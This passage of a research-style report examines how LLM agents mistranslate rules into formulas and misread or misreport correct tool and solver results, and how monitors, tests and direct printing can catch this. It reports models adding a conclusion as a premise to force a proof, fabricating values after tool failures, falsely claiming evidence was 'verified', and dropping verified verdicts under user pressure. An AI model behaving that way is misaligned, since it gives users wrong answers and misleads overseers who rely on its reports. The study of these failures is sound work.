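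In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs the fact that the last summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise. It then reported "uncertain", apparently because it didn't treat the proof as legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial. It reported "true", which was the expected answer, so an accuracy test would count the result as a success.

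Ordinary software can catch what GPT-5 did by comparing the premises before and after the proof. It can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistake this way because there is no earlier formal version to compare with. The judge missed that mistake, as well as a translation that turned a design *by* Max into a design that Max adores. Both reinterpretations appeared in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so reading it can help a reviewer. Both models are old and the rates may have changed, but separating translation from proof would still leave the translation unchecked.

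### Translating back and comparing

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a step so that a solver can do the comparison. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. The solver, Z3, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model tries to find which translation went wrong and repair it.

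They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repair, the two formulas agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Repairs based on Claude Opus 4.6's diagnoses raised agreement to between 85.3% and 94.7%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors less reliably. It attributed 84% of the traffic-rule failures to the first translation, but only 9% when the prompt no longer instructed it to examine the translations in order.

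Agreement between the formulas doesn't show that they match the original rule, because the solver compares them only with each other. Suppose the model first wrongly writes the late-fee rate as 1.5% per year. An accurate back-translation then reads "1.5% per year", the second formula also says 1.5% per year, and Z3 correctly finds the two equivalent. The check directly tests only the second and third translations. It helps with the first mainly because rules that are hard to translate tend to come out differently on each attempt. In a separate comparison of the English texts, a small language model classified about 16% of the rules that passed as changed in meaning, against about 29% of those that failed. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that the model's judgments are noisy.

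Comparing the back-translation with the original text would catch the yearly rate, but the judge is usually a language model. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) checked one such judge against human experts. When a translator called Herald had up to 128 attempts at each competition problem, the judge accepted a translation for 97.5% of the test problems, while the experts found a correct one for 62.7%. With a single attempt, the judge was slightly too strict, accepting 49.6% where people accepted 55.3%. Many attempts probably give a flawed judge more chances to accept a bad translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes a finer comparison that checks whether each clause in either version has a counterpart in the other.

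Using a judge's comments to improve the translation can create a similar problem. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) had a model revise its Lean statements until a language-model judge approved them. Compared with using Lean's error messages alone, this raised the success rate from 73.3% to 96.3% as scored by the same judge, but only from 74.3% to 76.3% as scored by a separate one. On 45 drafts chosen to be difficult, the judge that guided the revisions agreed with human annotators 71.1% of the time.

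Judges of this kind also become less useful as translators improve. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues work this out from three rates: the share of translations that are wrong (e), the share of wrong ones that the judge misses (m), and the share of good ones that it rejects (f). The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose m and f are both 10%, and take 1,000 translations. If 30% are wrong, the judge rejects 340, of which 270 are real errors. If 1% are wrong, it rejects 108, of which 9 are real errors. In the second case the reviewer has fewer rejections to examine but must read an average of 12 to find one real error, up from about 1.3, and may reasonably start to ignore the judge.

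### Sampling several translations

Sampling relies on the fact that wrong translations often disagree with one another or fail to produce a usable answer when run through a solver. Ni and colleagues' method, described earlier, discards translations that don't give exactly one answer before it takes a vote. With GPT-4, a majority vote among all 20 translations got 45.1% of the law-school questions right, and discarding those translations first raised this to 78.4%. The filtering is based on the solver's output, so no language model has to judge the translations.

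The gain depends on knowing that each question has exactly one right option among those listed. The late fee has no list of options, and a yearly rate gives one definite answer just as a monthly rate does, so discarding can't separate the two readings. On three other sets of logic problems, where accuracy was already close to 100%, discarding made almost no difference. If most of the 20 translations misread the contract in the same way, the wrong answer wins the vote. A good translation can also lose the vote, as happened in 16 of the 51 questions that GPT-4 still got wrong. With GPT-4o, the method uses about 125,000 tokens per question, compared with about 6,000 for a single translation.

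Some consistency checks don't need a list of options. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) use a prover to try to derive a plain falsehood from the translated premises. If it succeeds, the premises contradict one another. The prover detects the contradiction, though a language model then tries to fix the premises. Quan and colleagues also check for statements that are too broad, such as "all animals are mammals", but this check relies on a language model's general knowledge. Together with a step that analyzes each sentence's grammar, these checks improved the faithfulness of the translations by 18% to 40%, depending on the dataset.

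Another possible check, based on an experiment by Kim and colleagues, is to have the model try to prove a conclusion and its opposite in separate runs. If both proofs succeed, either a translation is wrong or the original premises conflict. On one set of 203 problems, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 problems per model and condition. After the researchers removed eight faulty problems, at most four such cases remained. So the check also finds mistakes in the source text, which could be useful for a company's own policies.

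### Testing on known cases

A company can also run the formal rule on cases whose outcomes it already knows. The reversed reminder clause would fail a test in which the company sends a reminder to a customer who turns out to have paid on time. Under the formula, this customer owes a fee, but the correct answer is that they don't. Checking the formula against a late fee worked out by hand would also reveal the error with the yearly rate. Ordinary software can compare the outputs with the known answers, so no language model is needed as a judge.

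The evidence for this method comes mostly from programs that a company writes once and reuses. In Trooskens and colleagues' test, checking programs against known answers caught every faulty one, but the first tests of Philipp's parser missed most of the planted errors. Tests find only the errors that their cases trigger, so a rule with several exceptions needs at least one test case for each.

Solvers can help choose the cases. When two formulas aren't equivalent, a solver such as Z3 can return a concrete situation in which they differ. For the two versions of the reminder clause, it might return a customer who received a reminder and owes no fee. Someone who knows the contract can then say, without reading either formula, whether that is possible.

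The known answers also have to be right. Ospanov and colleagues examined the 488 problems in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark that pairs competition problems with formal versions, and found that the two versions didn't match in more than half. They corrected over 300 formal statements, including 16 that were unprovable as written. For a request that an agent receives only once, there may be no known answer to check against.

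### Asking the user

If the text leaves something open, only a person can settle it. Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn a "neutral" result into a definite one, and that the system show these to a lawyer. For the faithful version of the reminder clause, the lawyer would only have to decide whether a reminder alone is enough to create a fee, and wouldn't have to list all the relevant background knowledge in advance.

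Wang and colleagues haven't measured how much time this would save or how often the answers would be right. The trained annotators' 19% disagreement suggests that some answers will depend on whom the system asks. That matters less if the person has the authority to decide what the company's policy means, but one party to a contract can't decide its meaning for both.

The proposal also works only when the solver returns "neutral". With the reversed formula, the solver finds that the customer owes a fee, so there is no missing assumption to ask about. To catch that error, the system would have to ask the user to confirm the formula, or a plain-language version of it, even when the solver has given a definite answer. Users might still miss the error, and asking them every time would require some of the effort that the solver was supposed to save.

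## Misreading and misreporting a correct result

Even if the model reads the contract correctly and the calculator returns the right figures, the customer can still get a wrong answer. The model has to read those figures and write an answer based on them, and no proof about the calculator covers that step.

Suppose the calculator returns three labeled values: the invoice amount ($12,000), the interest ($720) and the total ($12,720). The model can go wrong in four ways.

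| Failure | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| The model picks the wrong value | The late fee is $12,720 |
| It combines the right values wrongly | The total due is $13,440 (it added the interest to a total that already includes it) |
| It ignores the result | The late fee is $736.36 (it worked out its own figure) |
| It contradicts the result | The interest is $720, so there is no late fee |

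In all four cases, the log contains a correct call and a correct result, so a reviewer has to compare the log with the final answer to find the error. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes agents repeating false results, and *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents often make up a value when a tool fails. Those problems start with a bad or missing result rather than a correct one.

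### Finding a value in a long reply

Many tools return pages of data rather than a short reply like a calculator's. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested how well models read such long replies. They collected real replies from six web interfaces for hotels, car rentals, airline seats, shoes and company filings, and wrote 1,298 questions about them. The replies are in JSON, a text format that nests labeled values inside one another, and averaged 24,000 to 74,000 characters depending on the interface.

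A *lookup* question asks for one value, such as the area of a hotel room. A *filtering* question asks for every entry that meets a condition, such as all hotels with free parking. An *aggregation* question requires combining several entries, for instance by counting them.

Fifteen models answered the questions in two ways, by reading the reply and writing the answer directly, and by writing a short program that ordinary software ran on the reply. The table shows how often four of the models gave exactly the right answer by reading and by writing code.

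| Model | Lookup | Filtering | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4% / 72.6% | 44.4% / 63.7% | 46.0% / 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.8% / 65.3% | 41.9% / 50.0% | 59.6% / 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.2% / 84.8% | 41.6% / 60.9% | 53.4% / 79.3% |
| Llama 3 405B | 92.6% / 78.4% | 41.1% / 51.8% | 52.8% / 71.9% |

GPT-4o's best accuracy across all questions was 77%. The open model GPT-oss-120b reached 83.2% when it wrote code and had a schema, a description of how the reply is organized.

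Code did better on filtering and aggregation for every model except Mixtral-8x22B and Granite-3.3-8B, the two worst at writing code. Answering one question required finding all available rooms with a rate below $112.89. A model that reads the reply has to compare every room's rate with that figure, whereas a program does so with one line of code inside a loop.

On lookup questions, 10 of the 15 models did better by reading than by writing a program. These questions involve no comparing or adding up, so a program helps little, and writing one creates new chances for error. Some programs followed the wrong path through the nested values. Others assumed the wrong data type, which is easy to do when, for example, a reply stores prices as text beginning with "USD". Programs written by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never crashed, so nearly all the errors in their code were silent.

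Exact-match scoring exaggerates some of these gaps. It marks an answer wrong if the model adds a unit or an explanation, which models do more often when they write the answer themselves. GPT-oss-120b scored 0% on filtering by reading and 60.4% with code, a gap that probably reflects the format of its answers more than its ability to read. But even when a language model judged the answers leniently, no model came close to 90% overall.

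Code's advantage may also depend on how much the model reasons. When the prompt told the models to think step by step, reading beat code on aggregation for 10 of the 15 models, up from 5 without that instruction. Current models usually reason before they answer, so the case for code may be weaker now than the table suggests.

Many of the errors came from taking a plausible value from the wrong place. One reply described a trip from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki, and the model was asked where flight 1406, the first leg, arrives. It answered Stockholm, the final destination, instead of Helsinki. In the hotel data, three labels ("name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy") all seem to mean the name of a room, but their values differ.

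When Kate and colleagues cut each tool reply to its relevant parts, which shortened replies to about a twelfth of their length on average, accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. They used the known answers to decide what to keep, so a real system would gain less. Still, developers often control what their own tools return. If a calculator returns only the interest, the model can't mistake the total for the interest.

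When a model generates code to answer a question about a result, it still has to express the question as a program, which turns part of the reporting back into formalization. A reviewer can read and reuse the program, but any mistake in it recurs with every use. Someone must also make another routing decision for each question, choosing whether the model reads the result directly or writes code. The best model that Kate and colleagues tested recognized the type of question 80% of the time.

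### Newer agents still lose correct results

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are old models, and current ones probably find a value in a long reply much more reliably. But *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (October 2026) found a similar loss in agents that run PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. PHREEQC's reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Agent software now often saves such a long result to a file and shows the model only a pointer or a short preview.

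The study gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions and reran all 11,007 of their simulator calls to check whether they had computed the correct value before answering. Agents computed the correct value about as often when they had to retrieve the output from files as when the output appeared directly in the conversation, but they answered with that value less often. In one example, the simulation wrote the correct value to two files, and the agent's answer depended on which copy it read. A better simulator would not have prevented these errors, and measuring only final accuracy would not have shown where they occurred.

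*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with a wider range of tools, including real search engines, databases and code repositories. Each task has a list of facts that the answer should contain, and an agent passes if it scores at least 75% on that list. The best model passed 82.2% of the tasks.

A language model then assigned each of the roughly 6,900 failures one main cause from a list of 11. The agent misread a valid tool output in 7.6% of failures and combined correct outputs wrongly in another 12.0%. So about one failure in five began after the tools had returned what the agent needed. A further 18.7% came from the agent stopping too early.

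The newest models in the test had a different pattern. Combining outputs wrongly accounted for 25.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 19.8% of GPT-5.5's. A share of failures can rise because other failures become rarer, so the table uses each model's pass rate to convert these figures into shares of all tasks.

| Model | Failed | Stopped early | Combined results wrongly | Misread a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
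| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% | 12.2% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7% | 0.9% | 4.9% | 1.5% |

The newer version of each model failed less often overall but combined results wrongly in more of the tasks, probably because agents that used to stop early now reach the final answer and make their mistake there. Misreading stayed at about 1% of tasks. For an overseer this is a mixed improvement, because a wrongly combined figure in a complete answer is harder to spot than an answer that omits half of what the user asked for.

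These counts probably miss many small errors. An answer with one wrong fact out of five scores 80%, which still passes. The grading instructions also accept numbers within 5% of the correct one. A late fee of $736.36 is 2.3% above the correct $720, so the grader might well accept it even though it would overcharge the customer. Misreading a result and combining results wrongly are also hard to tell apart. Bandi and colleagues give averaging the wrong column as an example of a wrong combination, but it could just as easily count as reading the wrong field.

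### Ignored results and misread ones

MCP-Atlas has no category for an agent that receives a correct result and ignores it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does, and its numbers are very different. The paper studies groups of models that debate a question over several rounds. Out of 3,211 failed debates, models ignored or did not share a tool result or piece of evidence in 300 and misread one in only 14.

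Much of this difference may come from the tasks. Every MCP-Atlas task requires tools, and the replies are often long and structured. In the debates, some groups had no tools, and the others had a calculator, whose single number is hard to misread, or a search through text passages. A debate also creates more ways to ignore a result, because the agent that has it must pass it on and the others must accept it. Debating agents can agree too early, which an agent working alone cannot do, and groups that had done so were almost three times as likely as other groups at the same stage to ignore a tool result later.

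Pitre and colleagues put "ignored" and "not shared" in the same category, although an agent that doesn't share a result needs a different fix from a group that ignores one. A separate category (715 debates) covers failing to find evidence or connecting it to the wrong person, relation or question, and some of those cases might count as misreading in MCP-Atlas. Ignored test results could fall under another category, for corrections that agents disregarded (494 debates). Each debate could have several labels, whereas each failure in MCP-Atlas has one main cause, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

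A language model assigned the labels in both studies. Pitre and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on 200 debates and found good agreement, with a score of 0.84 out of 1 on the detailed categories, but this doesn't show that such labels are reliable in general. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested several models as judges on another set of agent records. Without extra guidance, the models scored only about 12 to 34 out of 100 at matching the error categories that people had assigned.

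A count of failures also doesn't show that the ignored result caused the failure. Errors with tools and evidence of all kinds were about as common in successful debates (39%) as in failed ones (38%). Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, found a different pattern in small open models that handle customer service. Breaking company rules and misunderstanding context stood out more than retrieving the wrong information from a complex tool output.

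So we can't conclude from the 300 and the 14 that agents in general ignore results twenty times as often as they misread them. The distinction is still useful, because ordinary software can detect some ignored results by flagging any number in the answer that appears in no tool output. For the late fee, this check would flag $736.36 but not $12,720, which the calculator did return as the total. It would flag $13,440, but it would also flag every legitimate sum that the model worked out without a calculator.

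### From a solver's verdict to an answer

Contradicting a result should be the rarest of the four failures, at least when the result is a single word. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied this case. They describe the whole process as a chain:

question → formula → verdict and certificate → checked verdict → answer.

A language model does the first and last of these steps. In the last step, which Huang and Deng call *narration*, the model writes the answer the user reads. To isolate narration, they assume that the formula is faithful and the checked verdict is correct.

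The answer still isn't the same thing as the verdict. Suppose a company wants to know whether its rules ever charge a late fee to a customer who paid on time. The solver searches for such a customer. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such customer is possible and the company's safeguard holds. If it returns "satisfiable", the safeguard fails. Huang and Deng write ρ (the Greek letter rho) for this fixed rule that turns a verdict into an answer:

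ρ(unsatisfiable) = holds, ρ(satisfiable) = fails.

The report is faithful if the model's conclusion equals ρ(v), where v is the checked verdict. A careless reader could easily take "unsatisfiable" as bad news, but here it is the result the company wants.

The experiments used five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single desktop or laptop computer. The formulas had only 8 or 10 yes-or-no unknowns. When the prompt was neutral, four of the models reported every verdict correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 cases.

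A separate test measured how often each model, under pressure from the user, disagreed with the verified verdict.

| Model | Disagreed with the verdict |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0% |

The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, tried to solve the formulas itself and ran out of time. In this test the software gave the user the checked verdict and only recorded the model's own answer, so the user saw none of the disagreements.

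Each percentage comes from only 40 cases, so even gpt-oss, which made no errors, could have a true error rate of up to about 7%. None of these is a leading model, and a current leading model may resist this kind of pressure much better. The neutral result is encouraging, and it is more relevant to routine work, in which nobody is trying to talk the agent out of its answer. More generally, misleading text beside a correct result can reverse the conclusion the model reports.

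The contract study by Wang and colleagues found a related failure without any such pressure, in which models attributed conclusions to a solver that hadn't returned them. But those models often hadn't run the solver, so they had no verdict to copy, whereas Huang and Deng's models had the correct verdict available.

### What a monitor has to compare

A company could add a *monitor*, a program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The answer contains both the model's restatement of the verdict and its conclusion, so three checks are possible. The table applies them to the safeguard on late fees when the solver has returned "unsatisfiable", so the right answer is that the safeguard holds.

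| What the model writes | Restated verdict against actual verdict | Conclusion against restated verdict | Conclusion against ρ(actual verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable, so it holds | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Unsatisfiable, so it fails | Pass | Reject | Reject |
| Satisfiable, so it fails | Reject | Pass | Reject |
| Satisfiable, so it holds | Reject | Reject | Pass |

The second and third answers are wrong, and only the last check rejects both without rejecting a correct conclusion. Huang and Deng prove that, in general, a monitor catches every reversed conclusion with no false alarms only if it compares the final conclusion with the answer that follows from the actual verdict.

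The proof depends on which inputs each check receives. The first check receives the solver's verdict and the verdict the model reports. Both are "unsatisfiable" in the first answer, which is right, and in the second, which is wrong, so the check can't reject one and accept the other. The second check doesn't receive the solver's verdict, so it can't distinguish "satisfiable, so it fails" from a faithful report of a run in which the solver did return "satisfiable".

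The first check is the natural one to build because it is easy to search an answer for the word "unsatisfiable" or the figure $720 and compare it with the log. But this check would miss the reporting error from the original late-fee example, "the total due is $720", because the figure is correct and only the claim about it is wrong.

Running the first two checks together would also catch both wrong answers. If the restated verdict is right and the conclusion follows from it, the conclusion must be right. This agrees with the theorem, because the two checks together use both the actual verdict and the conclusion. They would also reject the fourth answer, even though its conclusion is correct. Most companies would probably accept that false alarm, since an answer that misquotes the solver should be reviewed anyway.

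In practice, the monitor also has to find the conclusion in the text. Huang and Deng made this easy by having the models answer in two lines that a program could read. A customer email has no such format. If a second language model has to extract the conclusion, the monitor depends on that model extracting it correctly.

### Printing the computed answer

To catch every reversed conclusion, a monitor has to compute the correct conclusion, ρ(v), and compare the model's conclusion with it. The software could then print ρ(v) and not use the model's conclusion at all.

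Huang and Deng prove that a perfect monitor exists exactly when software can compute the answer, ρ(v), from the verdict, v, and that in this case the software can also deliver the answer itself. If the formula is faithful and the verdict is correct, the printed conclusion is correct whatever the model writes, and the rate of reversed conclusions falls to zero. The method never changes a correct answer, because a model that reported the verdict faithfully would also have given ρ(v).

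For the late fee, the software would take the interest from the calculator's result and print "Late fee: $720.00". With the made-up rates used earlier, this would raise the reporting rate from 0.97 to 1, and the chance of success from 0.875 to 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.902. If fixed code also sends every invoice to the calculator, the chance of success rises to 0.92, and every remaining error comes from formalization. The printed fee would then be wrong only when the calculator's input was wrong, so a reviewer could spend all their time checking the input. Huang and Deng similarly recommend that people examine the formula, since rechecking a verified verdict adds nothing.

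Having software print the answer protects only the text it prints. If the model writes the rest of the email, it could still wrongly say that $720 is the total due. A company can avoid this by sending only the printed line, or by giving the model a template with a blank that software fills from the calculator. The template can also contain a mistake, such as putting the interest in the blank for the total, but somebody can check it once and then reuse it.

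The same idea works when the result goes to another program instead of a person. If the agent has to create a new invoice, ordinary software can pass the $720 straight from the calculator to the invoicing system. The model decides to send the invoice but never retypes the amount.

Printing a result directly helps less when the result is long. A simulator's report contains thousands of values, and something has to select the one that answers the question. If the model writes a program to do this, the software can print the program's output without the model misreading it, but the program may still select the wrong value.

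### When the result doesn't determine the answer

Direct output requires the answer to be a *function* of the result, meaning that the same result always leads to the same answer. "What is the late fee?" meets this condition, but "Should we waive the late fee?" doesn't. Two customers may each owe a $720 late fee, though one had paid on time for ten years and the other has never paid on time. If the right decision is to waive the fee for the first customer and charge the second, no rule based only on the $720 can be right for both.

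The roster that Ana and Ben couldn't fill is another example. The solver returned "unsatisfiable", so software can print "No roster meets all the constraints". The manager will then want to know what to change, but the result doesn't settle that. Dropping any one of the four constraints would make a roster possible, and the manager may care much more about some than others.

Sometimes the developer can have the component compute more, so that its result determines the answer. The answer to "What is the total due?" depends on the invoice amount and the interest, so the calculator can add the two and return $12,720. The program could also decide waivers if the company adopts a definite rule, such as waiving the first late fee in any two-year period. It would then need the payment history as an additional input, and somebody would have to write and check the rule. The reporting step would no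 longer make the decision, but the additional specification and formal input would also need review.

When a tool has a reassuring name, it is easy to overlook that its result may not answer the question at hand. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash called a tool named "verify_wellness_evidence", which doesn't check whether the evidence is spatially plausible. The agent should have noticed a problem with the data and declined to report the findings as verified. Instead, it announced that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment". Printing the tool's result word for word would have been accurate, but a reader who saw "verified" might also have wrongly concluded that the evidence was sound, so the printed line would have to name what the tool had checked.

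Huang and Deng claim that in such cases, where the answer isn't a function of the verdict, no defense applied to the output can keep the rate of reversed conclusions below 100%. Their claim is about the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes. In ordinary use, a good model might recommend the right waiver nearly every time, and a monitor with access to the payment history could catch some of its mistakes. But the company loses the guarantee, because no check based on the calculator's result alone can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

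Many answers contain both kinds of statement. The late-fee email could open with a printed line stating the $720, followed by a paragraph in which the model recommends a waiver. The layout should distinguish the two, since readers might otherwise assume that the calculator supports the recommendation too. A reviewer who has checked the calculator's input can skip the printed line, but still has to read the paragraph and know enough about the customer to judge it.

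## How errors spread to later steps

An agent rarely stops after one calculation. It may put the late fee on an invoice, add the invoice to the customer's balance, use the balance to decide whether to suspend deliveries, and include all of this in a monthly report. If the model entered a yearly rate by mistake and the calculator returned $60, the balance, the decision and the report may be wrong even if every later step works correctly.

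Suppose that each step, meaning a complete call from routing to reporting, succeeds 98% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single error spoils the result, the chance of getting through 50 steps is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after about

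ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For s = 50%, that is 34 steps at 98% and 69 steps at 99%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that an agent can finish half the time. So if computation caused half of the errors, a verified component would double that length, even though it adds only one percentage point to each step.

Real agents sometimes repair their errors, and their success rate changes with what happened earlier, but the formula leaves out both effects.

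### Errors that cluster and errors that don't matter

When errors are concentrated in a few runs, more runs finish without an error than the formula predicts. Suppose that 90% of runs have no errors and the other 10% go wrong at every fifth step. The average success rate per step is still 98%, but 90% of runs finish without an error instead of 36%.

Successes and failures cluster in recorded runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. All three runs failed in 65% of model-task pairs, and all three succeeded in 12.5%. If every run had the same independent chance of success (about 24%), those shares would be about 45% and 1%.

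Lee also found that unusual tool calls cluster within runs. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used. After a call to a tool outside this list, the chance that the next call was also outside it was 22.7 percentage points higher. Successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task looked alike through the first half and differed measurably only from about three quarters of the way through. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by then would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. An unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake, and an agent that is already in trouble may try unusual tools, so the study is better evidence that these calls cluster than of why they do.

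Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes make a model more likely to make new ones. They gave 2025 models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then had them keep a running total as they received one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less often the model added the next number correctly, even when the researchers scored only that addition and ignored whether the starting total was right. Models that reason before answering mostly avoided this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A running total is an ideal subtask to route to a program, because a program's addition doesn't get worse after a mistake.

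Hou and colleagues test whether one error causes another by repairing the earlier error in a recorded run, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the later error still occurs. Keeping all tool results unchanged isolates the effect on the model's reasoning, but it leaves out errors that pass through a tool, as when a tool given a wrong rate returns a wrong fee. Their map of which errors tend to follow which is still useful for diagnosis. With it, GPT-oss-120B scored 37.2 out of 100 at identifying the kinds of error in one set of runs, up from 25.8.

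Many deviations don't affect the outcome. Mandl and colleagues call two results "process-equivalent" if they agree on every property that later steps use. Two invoices with different greetings but the same amount are equivalent for calculating the customer's balance. An invoice for $60 instead of $720 is not equivalent, and the error spreads to every step that uses the amount.

### What the boundary stops and what retries can repair

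Some of the model's mistakes, such as an invalid proof step or a query for a missing field, cause explicit errors when they reach a component, and the model can then try again. But the component still accepts the yearly rate, and the resulting $60 looks like any other computed result.

Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, works out how far retries can go. Each step consists of an attempt by the model and a deterministic check, and the agent moves on only when the check passes. If every attempt has at least a probability ε of passing, the chance that a step still hasn't passed after R attempts is at most

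(1 − ε)^R.

To pass all the checks in a task of K steps with probability δ, it is enough to allow

R ≥ ln(1 − δ^(1/K)) / ln(1 − ε)

attempts per step. With ε = 0.8, K = 50 and δ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 5.3, so six attempts are enough. That is a remarkable improvement, since without retries only about one run in 70,000 would pass all 50 checks.

The bound requires ε to stay above zero in every situation, including after several failures. A model that misunderstands a task the same way each time doesn't meet this condition. In Thompson's tests, up to three retries with error messages raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's success rate on one programming task from 48% to 98%, but the model's 1.3-billion-parameter version stayed at 0%. Thompson considers the bound conservative because error messages should improve later attempts, but Phi4-Mini's success rate fell from 60% to 58%.

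A more serious limit for overseers is that the formula counts passing the check as success. Suppose that in the 50-step task, with its 2% error rate, half the errors are loud and half are silent. The table shows what happens if a loud error ends the run and if the agent instead retries until the check passes.

| | Stops with a visible error | Finishes with a wrong result | Finishes with a right result |
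|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 39.5% | 24.1% | 36.4% |
| Unlimited retries | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |

Retries produce many more correct results, but also more silently wrong ones, because runs that would have stopped now continue and can pick up a silent error later. The share of finished runs with a correct result is 60.2% in both rows. A reviewer therefore has no more reason to trust a finished report than before, and has more of them to review.

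The check can also be wrong. In another of Thompson's experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then had to write the program to pass them. Ordinary software checked only that the tests were valid code. For a password validator, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B succeeded in 14% of trials and the 7B version in none, although the 7B version had solved a password task every time when it was given the tests. The two tasks may have differed in detail, but Thompson examined the failures and found that the model-written tests often expected the wrong result, such as error messages in the wrong order. Retrying couldn't help, because a correct program would have failed those tests. Thompson recommends that a person review the tests before the model writes the program.

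### Inserting an error and following it

A later step might still catch a silent error that has passed the boundary. Researchers have tested this by inserting errors before or after the component and tracking the agent through to its final answer.

Gurram used software to intercept an agent's first tool call and replace one value with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Each altered run was compared with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, 52.4% of answers were wrong in the unaltered runs and 74.5% in the altered runs. These figures include two models that rarely completed a valid tool call, so the change could have little effect on them. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none failed validation, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

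Of the 286 answers that went from right to wrong, 157 came from runs in which the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. Yet these agents could have noticed a mismatch, because their own request still contained "London". A model that has misread a contract has no such mismatch to notice, so its errors could be even harder for it to catch. The models are old, and the software didn't show them the tools' input formats, so current agents may recover more often.

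The inserted errors were also easy for an automated reviewer to miss. Three language models judged the answers against descriptions of the tasks, without access to the correct results, and found an increase in wrong answers of 2.5 percentage points instead of 22. They already marked most answers wrong in the unaltered runs.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) altered the results of tool calls while six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks. In most runs, one call either failed with an error message or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Agents treated an error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had worked normally, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general suspicion rather than detection.

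Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as missing it. Kraishan also told two of the models to check each result, which made no real difference. They detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

The wrong values had little effect on the records the agents left behind. These records matched those of a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, while two fault-free runs matched each other in 63.3%. But Kraishan altered only what the agents read, so matching records don't rule out harm. An agent could tell a customer the wrong balance while the company's records stayed correct.

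Incomplete data causes similar problems. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on tasks with real files and databases and inserted faults in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended that way, and 78.1% ended with the agent admitting that it had no result. In one run, the agent received half of a file's rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. A verified calculator given the same rows would also have returned $32,000.

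Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Ordinary code checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in any tool result and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved, while a stronger model checked for other problems. Wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of all runs with faults, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But recalculating the revenue from the same half of the rows would give the same $32,000. If the tool also returned the number of rows in the file, software could compare the counts and flag this silent error.

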